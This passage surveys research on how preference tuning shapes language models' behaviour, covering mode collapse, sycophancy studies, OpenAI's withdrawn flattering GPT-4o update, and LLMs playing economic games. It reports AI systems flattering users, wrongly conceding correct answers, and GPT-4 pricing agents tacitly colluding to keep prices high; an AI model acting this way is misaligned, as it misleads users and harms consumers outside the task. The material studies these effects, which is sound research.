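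Giving everything away becomes less common, although the reward model scores it above giving nothing or 20%. A choice becomes more likely only if its factor exceeds the average factor, which is 3.25 here, and the factor for giving everything is 2.72. Tuning therefore makes both the selfish and the very generous choices less common. An experimenter who looked only at the average gift would conclude that the model had become more generous and miss that its most generous answers had become rarer.

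The rewards alone determine which way tuning shifts the model's choices. Swapping the scores for giving nothing and giving half would make the model at β = 0.5 keep everything 92% of the time.

### Loss of variety in theory and in tests

When the reference model splits its choices evenly, β = 1 reproduces the raters' own split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this fails when the reference model already leans one way, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives A only 20% of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A with probability

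0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 27%.

Most raters prefer answer A, but the model usually gives answer B. If the reference model almost never gives A, the tuned model almost never does either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce this collapse in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For many pairs of answers, the reference model put almost all the pair's probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the answer gets longer. When the choice is between two single letters, the answers have the same length, so this kind of collapse may be weaker in games than in prose.

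Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best solution matches the reward model's preferences exactly. On OPT-1.3B, the simple version produced meaningless text. A version that kept the KL penalty for implausible answers worked better and reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

In the dictator example, a model that matched raters' preferences exactly would split the money equally 58% of the time and give nothing 8% of the time. In Engel's pooled experiments, 36% of people gave nothing. Even a perfectly matched model might therefore play differently from people, who sometimes keep money that they wouldn't praise someone else for keeping.

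*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the objective itself reduces variety, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it. A weak penalty is only one cause. Equal rewards don't restore variety, because they leave the reference model's odds unchanged. If giving half and giving everything both earned a reward of 2 in the example, the model would still choose them in the original ratio of 3 to 1 at every value of β.

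To make two answers equally likely after tuning, the rarer one needs extra reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities before tuning. At β = 0.5, if giving half starts out about three times as likely as giving everything, giving everything needs about 0.55 more reward. GX-Chen and colleagues used this principle to build a training method that raises the reward for good but rare answers, and they report more variety with no loss of quality.

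Real training may stop short of the formula's end point, but Kirk and colleagues found experimentally that RLHF significantly reduces the diversity of a model's output. Shapira and colleagues cite this result.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, with only one model in each pair preference-tuned. They simulated groups of people by raising the temperature or by describing a different person in each prompt. The models chose colours for 199 words and judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. No model matched the diversity of human answers, and the preference-tuned models generally gave less diverse answers than their counterparts.

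Four of the five preference-tuned models had learned from AI feedback. The only comparison involving human feedback was between Llama 2's base and chat models, so SFT may explain some of that difference. The study is therefore better evidence about preference tuning in general than about RLHF.

Murthy and colleagues also separated variation between individuals from variation within one individual, a distinction that matters for games. In the dictator game, some people reliably give nothing and others reliably give half. A single model that gives nothing on 35% of draws could match the overall human frequencies without representing either kind of person.

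Post-training as a whole also makes prose easier to recognise as AI-written. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written passages at similar lengths. The detector Pangram classified 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written, against 9.2% of the base models'. A uniform style doesn't imply that models will make the same choices in a game, but the result shows how much post-training can make a model's output differ from the text it first learned to predict.

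### Do raters reward agreement?

The best-studied form of approval-seeking is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the task. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five chat models it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The models also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

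Sharma and colleagues checked whether raters had encouraged this by analysing 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

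Tuning can magnify a slight preference by concentrating probability on the preferred answer. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise similar answers 56% of the time, a model that was equally likely to give either one will, after tuning at β = 0.1, favour the agreeable one 92% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This reward model was trained on both human and AI judgements. Each of the 266 test prompts stated a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to unusually persuasive falsehoods.

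Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning. But these mistakes became less common when the researchers instead took up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

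Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

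| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only modestly preferred agreement, and much of that preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved it. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly on mistaken claims about morality and relationships. Raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that resisted such claims. These results make it hard to argue that human raters generally reward flattery, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn to associate agreement with reward even from cases where agreement was right.

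AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

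Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when tuning increases a behaviour. (This is Itai Shapira, not the Eilam Shapira who compared base and chat models.) In the notation used here, the change in the behaviour's probability at the end point of training is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where p is its probability under the reference model, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

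The result holds for generosity as well as for sycophancy. In the dictator example at β = 1, the probability of giving at least half starts at 0.40, m₁ is 6.22, m₀ is 1.27 and Z is 3.25. The formula gives an increase of 37 percentage points, to 77%, which agrees with the table.

When tuning is mild, the factor p(1 − p) makes behaviour change most where the reference model chose each option about equally often, and hardly at all where it nearly always did the same thing. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average, so agreement may increase even if corrections score higher overall. In computational experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that such differences in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

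### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after changing the reward signals used to train it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

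In the longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI explains that it trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written guidelines, and appeal to users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

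Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believed that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

The checks before release failed for related reasons. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good.

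The episode shows that a modest change in the mix of rewards can noticeably change a model's manner. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The signal also differs from InstructGPT's training data, because ChatGPT users rated answers to their own messages, while the contractors mostly ranked answers to other people's prompts.

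### From agreeable answers to generous moves

A model can be sycophantic without being generous. Sycophancy favours the user, but in a game the other player is usually someone else. A model that negotiates on a user's behalf might please that user most by driving a hard bargain. Training for approval produces fair or cooperative moves only if the reward model also favours decent treatment of third parties.

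*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested five leading reward models on Moral Stories, a dataset that describes a situation and a person's intention, followed by two possible actions with their consequences. One action follows a social norm and the other violates it. Without being shown the norm, the models scored the version that followed it higher in 88% to 95% of pairs.

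This supports the approval explanation only indirectly. Many norms have nothing to do with sharing. Each text also includes a consequence, so a reward model may be scoring an unhappy ending instead of the action that led to it. An action labelled only "option F" in a payoff table gives the model much less to base a score on.

Searches have found no direct test, in which a reward model scores a selfish and a cooperative move in the same game. Such a test would be simple to run with open reward models. A researcher could add each move to the same game description, compare the scores, and then repeat this with neutral letters replacing words such as "cooperate". If the difference in scores disappeared, the reward model would have been responding to pleasant wording.

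The result might also depend on which base model the reward model was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love".

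The difference appeared even when the reward models had learned from identical preference data, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the base models' token probabilities. Nobody knows yet whether a higher score for "love" goes with a higher score for sharing money. If it does, two developers could use the same raters and still end up with one model more generous than the other.

### Correct answers and literal instructions

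Raters reward many qualities besides agreeableness. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of three RLHF datasets, found that the most dominant values in them were information-seeking and wisdom or knowledge. Training on such data could teach a model to treat a payoff table as an exam question and give the standard solution.

Shapira and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. They asked models to predict human choices in one-shot games, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium than the base models' were. However, the equilibrium was a fairly good guide to what people did in those games, with a correlation of 0.62. The post-trained models may therefore have moved closer to equilibrium by predicting people better, without any particular bias toward textbook solutions.

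Shapira and colleagues call the effect a normative bias, but they use the term for two different ideas. They expect preference tuning to favour answers that raters approve of, which they describe as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but they also cite closeness to Nash equilibrium as evidence of the bias. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the socially approved move is to cooperate and the equilibrium move is to defect, so a shift toward equilibrium in that game would be evidence against the approval explanation.

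Instructions can override both tendencies. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), researchers gave three GPT models different roles in a dictator game. Models with a selfish or competitive role consistently offered nothing, while those with a cooperative role gave money. Models with a neutral role fell in between. Models with an altruistic role did not give significantly more than those with a cooperative one. Chat models can therefore follow such instructions, but the experiment had no base model for comparison, so it can't show how much of that ability came from preference tuning.

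A reward model's scores also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. INF-ORM-70B ranked the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs when the prompt was a generic question, but in 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. A reward model might likewise favour defection after "maximise your points" and cooperation after a request for a fair outcome.

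To tell the explanations apart, experimenters can give the same one-shot game to a model before and after tuning, with and without a stated goal. If the tuned model defects more than the untuned one only when the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, literal instruction-following is the likely cause. If it also defects more without a stated goal, a preference for textbook answers becomes more plausible.

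## How did GPT-4-class models play economic games?

From 2023 on, researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and rival models on most of the games described so far. The models often split money equally and cooperated on their first move, but GPT-4 looked forgiving in one experiment and ruthless in another. Nearly all of these studies tested only post-trained models, so the cause of the behaviour remains unclear.

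### GPT-4 in repeated games

Akata and colleagues posted their first results in 2023 and published a larger version of the study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In the 2025 version, GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 played 1,224 ten-round games against each other and themselves. The researchers divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest in all six families of games, with 0.87 in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its overall score was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for Claude 2 and 0.70 for Llama 2.

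They then paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defects in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that. With the payoffs given earlier (8 each for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting alone), GPT-4 earns nothing in the first round and 90 points in the other nine. It would have earned 72 by cooperating in those nine rounds. GPT-4 therefore gains 18 points by defecting, but the program ends with 10 points instead of 82, so the pair earns less in total.

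Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving, but a player with no interest in revenge would make the same moves to exploit a partner who never retaliates. One variation supports that reading, because GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95 points, when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. However, in the 2023 version, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3 when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This counts against the reading, since a pure exploiter would have no reason to stop defecting on hearing that.

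GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again persisted through many smaller changes. The researchers varied the option letters, their order, the units and the cover story, and mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations of labels and units, both of which used coins. GPT-4 also played the same way in the last round as in earlier rounds, and didn't respond to changes in the probability that the game would continue. A player who reasoned from the equilibrium would respond to that probability, as people often do. GPT-4 made the equilibrium move for a game of known length but showed no sign of the reasoning behind it.

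The same failure to adapt lowered GPT-4's score in the Battle of the Sexes. The two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option pays 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other pays the reverse. People often take turns. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 chose the option that paid it 10 every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds that earns GPT-4 50 points, while taking turns would have earned it 85.

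GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the alternating pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's next move, it did so correctly from round 5. When they presented the game as one between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. They then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought, and it took turns from round 5.

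The change also helped human partners. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play both games, some against ordinary GPT-4 and others against GPT-4 with the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the second group coordinated more often and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not measurably change. The published article uses "base" for the chat model without the prediction step, so this part of the experiment does not include a base model in the usual sense.

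### GPT-4 beside 88,595 people

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared the OpenAI chat models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with 88,595 human players on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. Most of the human players were college and high-school students. The models received the same instructions and played each role in six games in 30 separate sessions.

| Game and role | GPT-4 | Human players |
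|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Equal split every time | Varied; many gave nothing |
| Ultimatum, lowest offer accepted out of $100 | Most often $1, with a second peak at $50 | Most often about $50 |
| Trust, sender | Usually about half | Often nearer the extremes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, first round | 91.7% cooperated | 45.1% cooperated |

GPT-3.5 cooperated in 76.7% of first rounds, and its choices varied more than GPT-4's. Neither model ever kept everything in the dictator game, although many people did. This looks like the combination of approval-seeking and concentration described in the previous section, but the comparison is with people, not with an earlier version of the same model.

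Mei and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk with a game in which the player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. The player earns money for each box opened but loses everything if one of them contains the single hidden bomb. Opening k boxes has an expected payoff of k(100 − k)/100, which is largest at k = 50. Both models usually opened 50, a risk-neutral choice. People varied far more, and a distinct group opened only one box.

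In the Turing test of the title, the researchers draw one move by a chatbot and one by a person, and the move that is more common among people wins. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly chosen person did, while GPT-3.5 did worse. But the test favours typical moves over human variety. As Mei and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always made the most common human move would never lose, although no human population behaves so uniformly.

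They also looked for the goal that best explains each player's choices, using the formula

value = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff.

The weight a player puts on its own payoff, b, is 1 for a purely selfish player. The best fit was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people, so the chatbots acted roughly as if maximising the pair's total. Maximising the total can't explain the equal splits, because at b = 0.5 every division of a fixed sum has the same value. A second formula, which uses the square roots of the payoffs, favours equality. The estimate also depends on the game, and was b = 1 in the ultimatum game.

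In Mei and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every GPT-4 session that had begun with cooperation switched to defection after the partner defected, as in Akata and colleagues' experiment. But GPT-4 then often returned to cooperation, even when the partner kept defecting, which it did not do in Akata and colleagues' experiment. Mei and colleagues' game lasted five rounds instead of ten and used instructions written for students, while Akata and colleagues used bare payoffs and always took the most probable token. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

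### One hundred rounds with a random partner

Longer games reveal problems that may not appear in ten rounds. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had GPT-3.5 and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, repeating each condition 100 times. The opponent cooperated with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

Before the main experiment, Fontana and colleagues checked that the models understood the game by asking about its payoffs, past moves and current scores. Most answers were 80% to 100% accurate, but only after they added running totals to the prompt, because Llama 2 was bad at adding up the history itself. The length of that history mattered even more. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 soon learned to defect. With the full record in the prompt, it drifted back to cooperating and did so in every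 round after round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, so the researchers used the shorter record.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, and switched to cooperating often once they cooperated more than about 65% of the time. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually, and it still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with hostile opponents. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated in nearly every round.

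The title's comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. Fontana and colleagues compared their results with published experiments in which people played each other, and a human partner can reward cooperation. The models played random opponents, which can't, so defecting earned more in every round. The prompt asked for as many points as possible in the long run, so Llama 3's low cooperation is the better strategy once it is clear from the play that a player's moves don't influence the opponent. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also played very differently despite coming from the same developer, so knowing that a chat model has been through post-training is not enough to predict how cooperative it will be.

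### Assigned personalities and the dictator game

Changing the prompt can move a single model across much of that range. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, the dictator-game study by Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell described earlier, also had GPT-3.5 play six-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in roles such as "selfless philanthropist" and "ruthless equities trader". Phelps and Russell created 450 simulated participants by combining 15 role prompts with random changes in capitalisation, pronouns, option names and option order. The study's averages cover three versions of GPT-3.5.

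| Role | Cooperation rate, Prisoner's Dilemma | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Neutral | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The pair's first version of the study, *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023), reported much larger differences, with cooperation ranging from 90% for altruistic roles to 14% for competitive ones. The selfish roles never cooperated with a partner who always cooperated, but did so in 29% of rounds with one who always defected.

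GPT-3.5's behaviour varied even within the neutral condition, which pooled three prompts that did not describe a selfish or generous character. With one prompt, it cooperated in 93% of rounds when the partner always cooperated and 32% when the partner always defected. With another, it cooperated less with the partner who always cooperated (44%) than with the one who always defected (59%). The choice of neutral prompt therefore determined whether GPT-3.5 appeared to reward cooperation.

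Play in the dictator game is just as sensitive to the prompt. In Phelps and Russell's experiment, the neutral roles gave 18%, less than the human average of 28.3%, but the instructions said that the aim was to earn money for oneself. According to Phelps and Russell, Brookins and DeBacker found GPT-3.5 fairer than people in this game. They also report that Horton asked GPT-3 models to choose between fixed divisions of money and told them to care about fairness, the total or themselves. Newer versions followed these instructions, but older ones chose the same way regardless. This would fit an effect of instruction-following training, though the versions may have differed in other ways too.

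A social setting can have the same effect as a role. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) presented the same games as conversations between friends, colleagues, company heads or industry leaders. According to Phelps and Russell's summary, GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting, while GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, GPT-4 almost always cooperated when the players were friends and almost never did in the other three settings.

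### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents could not communicate and were not told that their rival was also a program.

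Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts that differed in a few lines. In one, they repeated that the goal was long-run profit, and in the other, they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a single owner of both firms would have earned.

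Agents given the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this text affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment to an earlier point, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut its price, the agents also lowered theirs for several periods, but this response gradually faded.

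The incentives are those of a repeated social dilemma. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives figures for a version with four firms. Each earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the joint-monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34. If the others would respond by returning to the competitive price for good, the earlier formula gives the continuation probability needed to deter that cut:

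(0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

High prices are a sensible way to follow an instruction to maximise long-run profit when the market is likely to continue, and they don't require any preference for cooperation.

Some newer models still do this. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Lee tested four cheap models with reasoning set to the minimum, in markets where all four firms used the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and a DeepSeek model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and it lost customers. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms run by newer models chose quantities instead of prices. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside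 enforcement did.

### Why the cause remains unknown

Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 ignored the length of the game because its training on next-token prediction focuses it on the immediate context. Phelps and Russell attribute differences between versions of GPT-3.5 mainly to the amount of RLHF. Fish and colleagues leave open which part of training makes models avoid price wars. None of the three studies compared a model with its base version, so none can test these explanations.

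An invented example shows why that comparison matters. Each row describes a possible history of a model that now cooperates in 92% of first rounds, about the rate Mei and colleagues found for GPT-4.

| | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining explains it** | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| **SFT explains it** | 40% | 88% | 92% |
| **Preference tuning explains it** | 40% | 45% | 92% |

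The finished model gives the same test result in all three cases, so comparing it with the human rate of 45% doesn't distinguish them either. A researcher who could also test the base model could rule out the first history but could not tell the other two apart. Outsiders generally have only the finished model's results for GPT-4, which correspond to the last column.

Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because successive models can also differ in size and pretraining data. A difference between two studies can also easily come from their instructions. GPT-3.5's rate of cooperation with a steady cooperator differed by 49 percentage points between two neutral prompts, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and people in Mei and colleagues' first rounds.

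Pretraining is also a serious alternative explanation because these games are famous. Textbooks and articles explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, recommend strategies for it and report how people play. A model could reproduce permanent retaliation or an equal split from such text even if no rater had rewarded it. Replacing "cooperate" with the letter J hides the name of the move but not the familiar payoffs. Phelps and Russell suggest that the models' expectations of how a ruthless trader behaves came from the training text.

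### Comparing one model at every stage

The stage-by-stage test described earlier, which is possible with model families such as Olmo 3, can separate these explanations. For each prompt, the researcher records the probability of cooperation at every checkpoint and subtracts each value from the next. Each difference is the change over one training stage, and together they add up to the total change between the base model and the final one.

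Using identical prompts removes much of the effect of wording, because a phrase that encourages cooperation equally at every checkpoint cancels out when one checkpoint's results are subtracted from another's. Some phrases will affect a chat model more than a base model, so the researcher still needs many versions of each game, with neutral labels, both orders of the options, and both plain and chat formatting. Unfamiliar stories and payoffs help show whether a change depends on the model recognising a famous game. Questions like Fontana and colleagues' can identify checkpoints that misread the rules.

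If two checkpoints each cooperate about half the time and a researcher samples 30 answers from each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. With 1,000 answers each, it falls to about 4. Reading each checkpoint's answer probabilities directly avoids this sampling error, although results can still vary between prompts.

Shapira and colleagues' pairs of base and post-trained models hold pretraining fixed but can leave the effects of SFT and preference tuning combined. Even a full set of checkpoints can show only which stage changed a model's behaviour, not what in that stage caused the change. The preference stage of Olmo 3's Think models, for example, used no human comparisons, so a change there could not be due to raters favouring fair answers. To test whether raters' judgements have that effect, a researcher would have to run preference tuning twice from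 the same SFT checkpoint, once with comparisons that favour generous answers and once without them.

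## Does post-training make models cooperate more or less?

In social dilemmas played over many rounds, small open models cooperate less, on average, after post-training than before it. Most of the drop occurs during SFT, before any preference tuning. This is the main result of *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven models stage by stage. However, the models differed a great deal, and several of the base models hardly responded to the payoffs.

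### Seven models at three stages

Liu, Du and colleagues tested the base model, the SFT checkpoint and a later checkpoint from each of seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They call the later checkpoint "Aligned", a label that covers several kinds of training.

| Model family | Training between SFT and "Aligned" |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | DPO |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO |
| Zephyr 7B, built on Mistral | DPO |
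| Tülu 3 8B, built on Llama 3.1 | DPO |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B, built on Qwen3 | RLHF |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO |

Only InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade went through RLHF. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data consist of 125,000 pairs from the Delta Learning rule, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The Olmo results therefore can't show what human raters reward.

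The models played the public goods game, the trust game and five others. In the common-pool game, players draw on a shared resource that yields less per unit as total extraction rises. In the donation game, each of three players can pay to benefit both of the others. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays. In the Assurance game, joining a project benefits a player only if enough others join. The fifth, the Traveler's Dilemma, is explained below.

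Liu, Du and colleagues had each checkpoint play 200 rounds against copies of itself, with either the last two rounds or the last forty visible. They told the models to score as many points as possible in the long run and gave the chance of another round as 99%. The models wrote a rationale before each choice. The researchers repeated this five times at each of 84 payoff settings and also collected 20 one-shot decisions per setting.

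With a 99% chance of another round, full cooperation can be an equilibrium in all of the public goods and donation settings, unlike in Akata and colleagues' ten-round games. The chance of another round only has to reach (T − R)/(T − P), which is at most 0.75 in the public goods settings and at most 0.91 in the donation settings.

### Cooperation rates with forty rounds visible

The table gives average cooperation rates at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation.

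| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Common pool | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Donation | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| Assurance | 87% | 81% | 85% |

Post-trained models also cooperate less than base models in the trust game. Across all 68 payoff settings in these six games, the SFT average was below the base average in 66, and the Aligned average was below it in 64. The drop was smallest in the Assurance game, where cooperation requires coordination but no sacrifice, because joining is the best choice even in a single round if the others join.

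Post-trained models also responded more to incentives. In the public goods game, Liu, Du and colleagues cut each player's return on a contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4. Fitted contribution rates fell by about 3 percentage points for base models, 10 for SFT models and 11 for Aligned models.

The averages conceal a sharp split between families. These are the public goods contributions at the easiest setting:

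| Model family | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Olmo 3 | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

Post-training did not push every model in the same direction. Three of the seven base models contributed almost always, and their average fell to 42% after SFT and 28% at the Aligned stage. The other four contributed in fewer than half of their decisions, and their average rose from 30% to 44% and then 53%. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a model that contributes 99% of the time has almost no room to rise. The three families that started high also account for about 90% of the gap between base and Aligned models in the easiest donation setting.

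### Were the base models playing the game?

The contribution rates of those three base models stayed within half a percentage point as the return on contributions halved, which suggests that even a rate of 99% did not reflect a decision to cooperate. InternLM2's base model chose the cooperative action between 35% and 46% of the time in all five games in the first table, whatever the payoffs.

Base models have had little training on this kind of task. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which also compares training stages, always starts with SFT because that stage teaches a model to put an option number where the answer belongs. Without it, a base model may produce a valid label for reasons unrelated to the game. Some base models do respond to the payoffs, though. The Olmo 3 base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff a little and 30%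 when it reduced it a lot, a larger difference than in either of its post-trained versions.

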